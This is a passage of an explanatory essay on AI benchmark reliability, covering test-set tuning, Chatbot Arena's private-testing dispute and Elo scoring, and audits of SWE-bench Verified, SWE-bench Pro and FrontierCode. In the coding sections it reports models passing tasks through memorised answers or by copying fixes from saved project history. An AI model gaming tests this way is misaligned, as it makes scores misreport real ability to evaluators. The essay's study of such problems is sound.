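Rankings can stay largely the same even when researchers deliberately misuse a test set, provided they all misuse it equally. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image and three language benchmarks. They chose training settings, such as the learning rate, using either separate data or the test set. Tuning on the test set raised average accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points on one language task. When all eight designs on a benchmark were tuned this way, the best one always stayed first, and only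 two neighbouring pairs swapped places across the five benchmarks. When only one design was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 designs overtook at least one rival. Fregonara and colleagues tried settings at random, so using earlier scores to choose the next settings might have distorted the results more.

### Language models

ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same pictures, whereas each language-model developer assembles its own text, much of it from the web. One model may therefore have an advantage because it has seen far more material resembling a test than another. The training data can even include the test itself, a form of contamination that has been a particular problem for coding benchmarks. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a small GPT-2 model trained on public test sets got strong leaderboard scores without gaining much general ability.

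Differences in how much relevant training models have had can distort comparisons even if no test questions leak. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this may explain why one family of models seems better than another, and suggest giving every model the same relevant training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure similar skills had produced contradictory rankings, which became more alike after the models received the same training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, using a method that needs no separate training examples.

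These results suggest that stable rankings are still possible, but not from the scores people usually publish. Agreement between benchmarks has the same limit as Regnault's comparability test, since two tests can agree and both be wrong. A ranking after extra training measures a model's potential, which may not help someone who wants to use the model without that training.

Many language leaderboards also combine several tests into one ranking, which creates a problem that ImageNet did not have. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two more models come third and fourth on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can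 reorder the leaders, and that benchmarks with more varied tasks are necessarily more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

The hardest problem is finding ground truth for models that outperform the people grading them. Researchers can use one model to grade another and correct the grader's bias with a few human labels. But according to Hardt, when the new model is at least as good as the grader, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

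## Chatbot Arena: a leaderboard disputed by its contestants

A fixed set of test questions can leak into a model's training data. Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers launched in 2023, avoids this by letting visitors write their own questions. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two language models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can vote for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. The site chooses which two models appear, and its operators turn the votes into a public leaderboard. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

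By 2025 AI companies were competing hard for first place on Chatbot Arena. That April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site favoured a few large companies, partly because they could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. The paper estimated that this could add about 100 points to a score, while the site's operators put the gain at about 11.

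### From votes to scores

Ranking models by their share of wins would reward those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each contestant i a strength βᵢ. The probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Arena then multiplies the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. In terms of the resulting scores R, the formula becomes

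P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400).

The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two models' scores. A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51% of the time, one with a 50-point lead 57%, and one with a 100-point lead 64%. The formula also covers models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time.

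A vote records which answer somebody preferred, with no answer key to check it against. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that this kind of voting rewards answers that seem helpful but does much less to penalise false or unsafe ones. More votes can make the scores more reliable, but they can't show that people prefer the better answers.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, entered the leaderboard in second place. Users who tried Maverick were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it.

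The model on the leaderboard was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and not the public version of Maverick. Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten their policy.

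The votes may have been sound, since people could really have preferred the experimental model's answers. The ranking misled readers because they thought it described the model they could download.

### The critics' case and the operators' reply

Singh and colleagues' study, which appeared later the same month, drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that companies were testing in private, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had built it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image understanding. This method is imperfect, since several models that the researchers listed as LMArena's own answered that they were ChatGPT.

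Several of the critics worked for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors' models. Their stake in the ranking is a reason to check their figures carefully, but the leaderboard's operators had a stake in it too.

The critics called private testing an unstated policy that only some providers knew about, and found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. These accounts are compatible, because some providers may not have known about the published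 rules. More importantly, both sides agreed that a company could test many variants and the site would publish scores only for the ones it released.

The dispute over data was partly about what counts as an open model. Companies whose models appear in more battles see more of the visitors' prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said that open models accounted for 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models whose weights anyone can download (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, about two percentage points below the operators' figure.

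The critics and the operators disagreed about which models visitors should see. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of the battles the critics collected, whereas Reka, a small company, never got above 3.3%. These are maximums from samples of 100 to 200 battles a day, so they exaggerate the usual difference. The operators did not deny showing some models more often than others. They said they favored the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

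Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Removing a model can distort the ranking if the prompts later change. In their simulation of four models and two kinds of task, model D usually lost to model B on the first task but beat it 80% of the time on the second. If D retired before the second task became common, it ranked too low, and the order of the other models changed too. The simulation shows that the problem can happen, but not how badly it affected the real leaderboard. The operators promised to mark retired models clearly.

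### Does training on Arena data help?

The critics suspected that companies could use their extra data to tailor models to Arena's visitors. Visitors' prompts often recur, and 7.3% of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

To test the suspicion, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material but with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For ArenaHard, a GPT-4o model judged the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

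| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%, while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result was not evidence about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's (a correlation of 98.6%). LMArena's objection was still fair, because that match might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

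Later evidence from Arena's operators supports the critics' general point. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, using 5 million votes from the site together with written scoring criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. The result may not carry over to text models, and the scoring criteria may have contributed to it, but this time the evidence came from live human votes.

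### How much can private testing add?

The argument over 11 points and 100 points comes down to a calculation that is fairly easy to check. Suppose a model plays 3,000 battles against opponents of equal strength. Each vote is then like a coin toss, and the model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 points of Arena score. The score therefore has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and in general

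standard error ≈ 347 / √(number of votes).

Suppose a company enters 50 identical copies of one model. Their scores will differ by luck alone, and the highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The best copy should therefore score about 14 points too high. With 27 copies, the number of variants the critics attributed to Meta, it should score about 13 points too high. Levine used the same effect to challenge Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, by picking the best of several thresholds in random data.

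The critics' appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but it uses an approximation that overestimates for so few variants. The operators got 11 from a simulation based on real Arena data. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on this question.

Larger gains require real differences between the variants, which Singh and colleagues assumed in their simulation. The main text of their paper now gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box still gives about 100 from ten. These gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points, respectively. The operators objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, they added that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between models, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's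 job".

If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of s, the share of the winner's lead that is real rather than noise is s²/(s² + 6.3²). The table applies this formula to the best of 50 variants, each with 3,000 votes, and shows its expected lead over the average variant.

| Spread of true scores (s) | Winner's lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
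| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| 44 points | 100 | 98 | 2 |

The operators measured only the gain from luck, shown in the first row, while the critics included the whole lead that the best variant has when variants differ. A gain of 100 points is possible, but nearly all of it would come from choosing a model that Arena's voters actually prefer.

Nobody has published the private scores, so the actual spread is unknown. In a small experiment, the critics entered two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference of 38 points with a margin of error of about 34. They also entered two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from such noise if it can publish only the higher of two scores.

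### Why both kinds of gain matter

An extra 14 points turns an even contest into one that the model wins 52% of the time, but it can move the model several places in the ranking because the leading models are so close together. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the operators' ranking software, includes a sample leaderboard made from votes released in July 2025. The models in fourth to eighth place are within about 8 points of each other, so adding either 11 or 14 points to the eighth model would have put it fourth.

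The operators were right that new votes reduce this advantage, but they do so slowly if the old ones are kept. If the 3,000 votes used to choose which variant to release happened to overrate it by 14 points, adding 2,000 new votes would reduce the error to about 9 points, and reducing it to 1.4 would take 27,000 new votes. Excluding the original 3,000 would remove the error at once.

Fresh votes don't remove the benefit of choosing among variants that differ. Suppose two equally good bakeries enter a competition, but only one may first have the judges taste 27 of its cakes in private and then enter the one they like best. The judges will probably prefer its cake, and a customer who shares their taste should buy it, but the result doesn't show that it is the better bakery. The operators' defence likewise works for someone choosing a model to use, while the critics' complaint is about comparing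 companies. Letting every company test privately makes the rules fairer, but a company that can afford to build 27 variants still has an advantage over one that can afford two.

It also depends on whether the voters' preferences are a good guide. According to the news site The Decoder, LMArena said it was a good thing if testing helped companies adapt their models to the preferences of millions of people. The Llama 4 episode is a counterexample, because Meta adapted a model to voters and then released a different one to the public.

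### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the operators' reply and with entries up to October 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a public record of changes to the rankings.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted; the stated policy is to publish results only for publicly available models |
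| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted; providers may test as many as the site has room for |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | The changelog records no such rule |
| Choose pairings that most reduce uncertainty | The operators defended showing the best models more often, but changed how they weight the votes |
| List every retired model | Promised; the changelog directs readers to public updates on GitHub |

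In July 2025, Chatbot Arena began giving less weight to battles involving models that appear often, which keeps those models from dominating the calculation. The change also widens the confidence intervals and produces more ties. It can't show how a retired model would have done on newer prompts.

In their reply, the operators had promised that if a company tested more than ten variants at once, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 more votes. The policy they introduced on 18 September 2025 is broader but less exact. It gives any model that a company tests anonymously and then releases a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes. Readers can see from the tag that the score may partly reflect luck, but not how many variants the company tested.

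Other changes made the rankings easier to check. Since November 2025 Arena has shown a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position. In December it released its current ranking code and admitted that nobody had maintained the older public version since the project became a company. In April 2026 it published the whole history of its leaderboards. The changelog also records faults the operators found themselves. In May 2026, for example, they reported that voters in a new kind of battle favoured the answer on the left, and added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for it.

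### How few votes can change the leader

Other researchers tested how easily the top position could change if a few votes were removed or reversed. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change the order most. In one set of past Arena votes, removing two votes, or 0.003%, put a different model first. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) applied a different search to 57,477 Arena votes and found that changing the top model required removing five votes or reversing three.

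These results are less serious than they sound, because both teams deliberately picked the most damaging votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, the overall ranking hardly moved. Two votes can decide first place only when the top two models are almost tied. The researchers also tried to swap two neighbouring models at a chosen place in each dataset's ranking. On average, they needed 13 times as many changes to put the confidence interval of the model that moved up wholly above the other's as they did to swap the ranks alone. Even so, changing no more than 5% of the votes was enough to separate the intervals in several datasets. The results mainly show that a single rank hides near-ties, which Arena now helps to correct by showing a range of ranks.

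### Settled or outlived?

The two sides almost agree that luck in private testing adds about 11 to 14 points, and that anything much larger comes from real differences in how much voters like the variants. They still disagree about whether a company should be able to hide its unsuccessful attempts. The critics presented their work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the operators kept the policy.

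People have kept using the site despite the dispute. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), for instance, uses two of its public collections of votes to study what individual users prefer. In June 2026 the operators launched a leaderboard for AI agents that tracks behaviour such as retries and signs of disapproval instead of relying on votes alone. In July they launched another that also takes account of factual accuracy, which partly addresses the old complaint that voters reward answers that merely sound good.

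For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards in general. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and all preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model. The sample is tiny, and five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, so some of these opinions may have formed during the interviews.

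Still, their attitude suggests why the dispute could fade without a resolution. One of them described a ranking as a way to narrow the search before testing models personally. Someone who uses it that way is barely affected if the fourth and eighth models should have swapped places. The answer matters much more to a company that wants to advertise that it ranks first.

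## Coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Chatbot Arena relies on voters because most conversations have no answer key. Code looks easier to grade, since anyone can run it and see whether it works. SWE-bench, which university researchers released in 2023, uses automated tests to check whether language models can fix problems in real software. A subset called SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of coding ability, and AI companies quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the subset, said that higher scores on it no longer showed real progress. Five months later OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark it had recommended instead.

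### How hidden tests grade a fix

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a code change, often with tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this history into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 submitted changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then kept only the tasks where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it, which left 2,294.

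A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. It writes its own fix without seeing the tests. A program then runs two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the model has solved the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check whether the model has broken something else.

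The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Every task has a built-in positive control, because the human fix passes the tests, but this shows only that the tests accept one correct answer. Programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, and the people who wrote these tests were checking one particular fix.

### How 500 tasks became "Verified"

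OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a task that a model had almost no chance of passing. A user had complained that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required the function to show a warning with particular wording, which the developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove tasks like this. They asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each, and dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. About 540 remained, and 500 of those became SWE-bench Verified.

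The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Easier tasks could explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The research group Epoch AI later looked for mistakes that the reviewers had missed. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, these invalid tasks would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. Brand and Denain called the error rate "relatively low" but warned of a high risk of contamination.

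### The February 2026 audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reached a much harsher conclusion. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number |
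|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the code that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue because pylint's diagram generator ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data each variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests begin by importing that function, but the issue never mentions its name. A model could fix the diagrams correctly but call its function `read_hint`, and the tests would stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

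Another flawed task comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original programmer fixed three bugs at once and wrote tests for all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

If no model could honestly pass any of the 82 flawed tasks (49 + 26 + 7), the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left only 2.7 points of real improvement. The true limit could be higher, because OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" and a model might pass some by guessing a function's name. It could also be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and some of those may also be flawed.

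Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's estimate. The two teams examined different tasks and may have judged them by different standards. But both searched mainly among tasks that models had failed, which misses flawed tasks that models pass for the wrong reasons. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed" but still repeats the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

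### Passing tasks that should be impossible

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. These tasks worked as a negative control, because a model with no inside information should nearly always fail them. One required a new setting called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, which the issue did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

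The model did not work out the name from the issue, which was all it was supposed to have. This doesn't prove that it had memorised the benchmark, because a programmer who had read Django's release notes would have had the same advantage. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points the best score had gained in the previous six months.

OpenAI then looked for more direct evidence by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

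This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because a model may remember a fix it could have written anyway. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for contamination in 2023 by comparing older tasks with newer ones, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved so few tasks that the check could hardly have revealed much.

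### What the maintainers thought

A benchmark whose tests reject correct fixes will underestimate what models can do. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found an error that leads to overestimates instead. For a study published in March 2026, it asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if they were deciding whether to merge them. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI.

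The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some had untidy code or didn't match the project's style, while others broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem. METR also estimated how long a task would take a person if Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing it. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval, although METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

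METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes without identifying them. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Some of the rejections may reflect changing standards and others disagreement among maintainers, but in either case a maintainer's decision is not ground truth.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 points below the test scores. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally inconsistent about human- and AI-written code, which may not be true.

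The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and improves the change. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also accepts that the benchmark may still be useful for comparing models, much as ImageNet was better at ranking models than at predicting their accuracy.

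### Why the errors do not cancel

Tests can reject good fixes and accept bad ones, and these errors may cancel out in one model's score but not in another's. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks. For the first, the tests reject 10 good fixes and accept 10 bad ones, so it has actually solved 60. For the second, they reject 2 good fixes and accept 30 bad ones, so it has actually solved 32.

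OpenAI and METR also applied different standards. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the tests would reject a working fix, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a given fix. A fix can work and still be too messy to merge, so one audit could count it as good and the other as bad. Subtracting one error rate from the other would therefore give a meaningless number.

The studies seem to conflict over how often the tests reject good work. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid fix for only one issue. The sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The maintainers also applied the stricter standard, so they could have rejected a fix that worked.

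Another reason is that METR examined failed changes, whereas OpenAI examined tasks. When a model fails a task with an unfair test, the failure is still deserved if its fix was bad. Suppose the tests for 10 out of 100 tasks reject every correct answer. A model that can fix 40% of the bugs will fail 64 tasks, but only 4 of those failures will be unfair. A model that can fix 90% will fail 19, and 9 of them will be unfair. The same faulty tests account for 6% of the weaker model's failures and 47% of the stronger one's. This helps explain how an unchanged benchmark can seem accurate when models are weak and become misleading as they improve.

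### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 longer and harder problems from 41 projects and calls the benchmark "contamination-resistant". Some of the problems are private, but 731 are public. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, expecting a "clearer signal" of advanced coding ability (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). When OpenAI ran its contamination check on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than before, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

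The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task.

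| | AI agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks where the main problem was tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. Neither review covered the 61% of tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts would miss any broken tasks among them.

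Many of the flaws were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The audit also counted tests that accept incomplete fixes, which raise scores rather than lower them. The engineers found this problem more than twice as often as the agents did.

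The audit figures also show that the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks. Excluding tasks whose main problem was weak tests, the agents' review found about 170 broken tasks and the engineers' about 180. A model that failed all of these could score at most 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 of them. It may have guessed the missing details or learned the answers in training, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Telling these explanations apart would require the results for each task.

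According to The Decoder, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had passed by copying the correct fix from a project's saved history. Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the original issue.

### Who audits the benchmarks

OpenAI sells the models that these benchmarks measure, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI announced the July audit as it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had also done unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro. Running GPT-5.5, it scored 31 points on that benchmark, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark,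 Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

This doesn't make the audit wrong. Artificial Analysis had already abandoned the benchmark for a different reason, and anyone can look up the pylint test and see that it requires a name the issue doesn't give. OpenAI had also helped make the benchmark it criticised. Still, the examples it chose to publish can't show whether it judged the other tasks fairly.

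Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either 2026 audit. In 2024 it had released the reviewers' notes for every task they examined. If the newer verdicts were public, other researchers could dispute individual decisions and recalculate each model's score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit results, any hidden requirements, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

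Developers have been slow to change what they report. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a SWE-bench Pro score with a footnote about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Companies also publish scores on their own private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

### Grading by maintainers' standards

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into the benchmark itself. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed any of them. Such a change scores zero.

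FrontierCode handles the pylint problem by having a language model adapt the hidden tests to the names the AI coder chose. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the graders, then writes a correct solution that differs from the official one and checks that it passes. These checks are a negative and a positive control, and the positive control is more demanding than SWE-bench's because it doesn't reuse the official solution.

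Cognition reports an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, although the same article elsewhere describes the 81% as a reduction in errors of both kinds. Cognition made the comparison itself and keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders cannot check them as they can public SWE-bench tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

Maintainers' criteria can be debatable too. One FrontierCode task is to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The objection is reasonable for a maintainer, but a critic could call it another hidden requirement.

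The difference is whether a good programmer could have worked out the requirement. Nobody could deduce the name `get_annotation` with confidence, but someone who finds a bug in one place can be expected to look for the same bug in similar code nearby. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) deliberately tests for this thoroughness. When Cognition released it in October 2026, the best model scored 45.5%. Cognition also published an unfavourable result for its own model, SWE-2, which fell from 50.0% on the previous version to 23.9%.

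The people who built the new version also found that merged code was a poor reference solution. In 80% of the tasks, they changed the solution the project had originally merged. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would now reject about a third of the human fixes their projects had accepted.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Benchmarks outside coding have similar problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that had introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, especially for ideas such as harmlessness. When two reviewers assessed the same article, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0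 is what chance would produce).

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The calculation is often simple. For a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks, the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 3.5 points either way. But the margin of error covers only chance, and calculating it would not have revealed that 82 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had serious flaws.

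SWE-bench would have done well on some of the review's criteria. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and SWE-bench took its tasks from real projects. But many of its flaws came from using real projects, because programmers had written the tests to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's. Bean and colleagues also recommend controlling for unrelated skills that can affect the result, which for SWE-bench would include guessing the name another programmer had given a function.

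*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to separate a model's ability from its scores by analysing many benchmarks together. The method looks for a few underlying abilities that explain the pattern of scores, while allowing for measurement error and the general advantage of larger models. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that did not allow for measurement error. Combining benchmarks should reduce the effect of mistakes peculiar to one of them. It would help much less if several coding benchmarks drew on the same public code and that code had leaked into the training data, because their scores could all rise together and look like an improvement in skill.

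## Explaining a network's decision: saliency maps and attention weights

An explanation of why a neural network gave a particular answer is even harder to check than code, because nobody has a list of the network's real reasons. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that researchers who knew what mattered to a model's decision would have no need to estimate it. Two disputes about such explanations began in 2018 and 2019, one about maps that show which pixels affect an image classifier's decision and the other about the weights that some language systems give to different words. In both disputes, researchers often had to test one doubtful instrument with another.

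### What a saliency map shows

An image classifier gives each class a score. A saliency map shows how much each pixel affects the score for one class, and the simplest version is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

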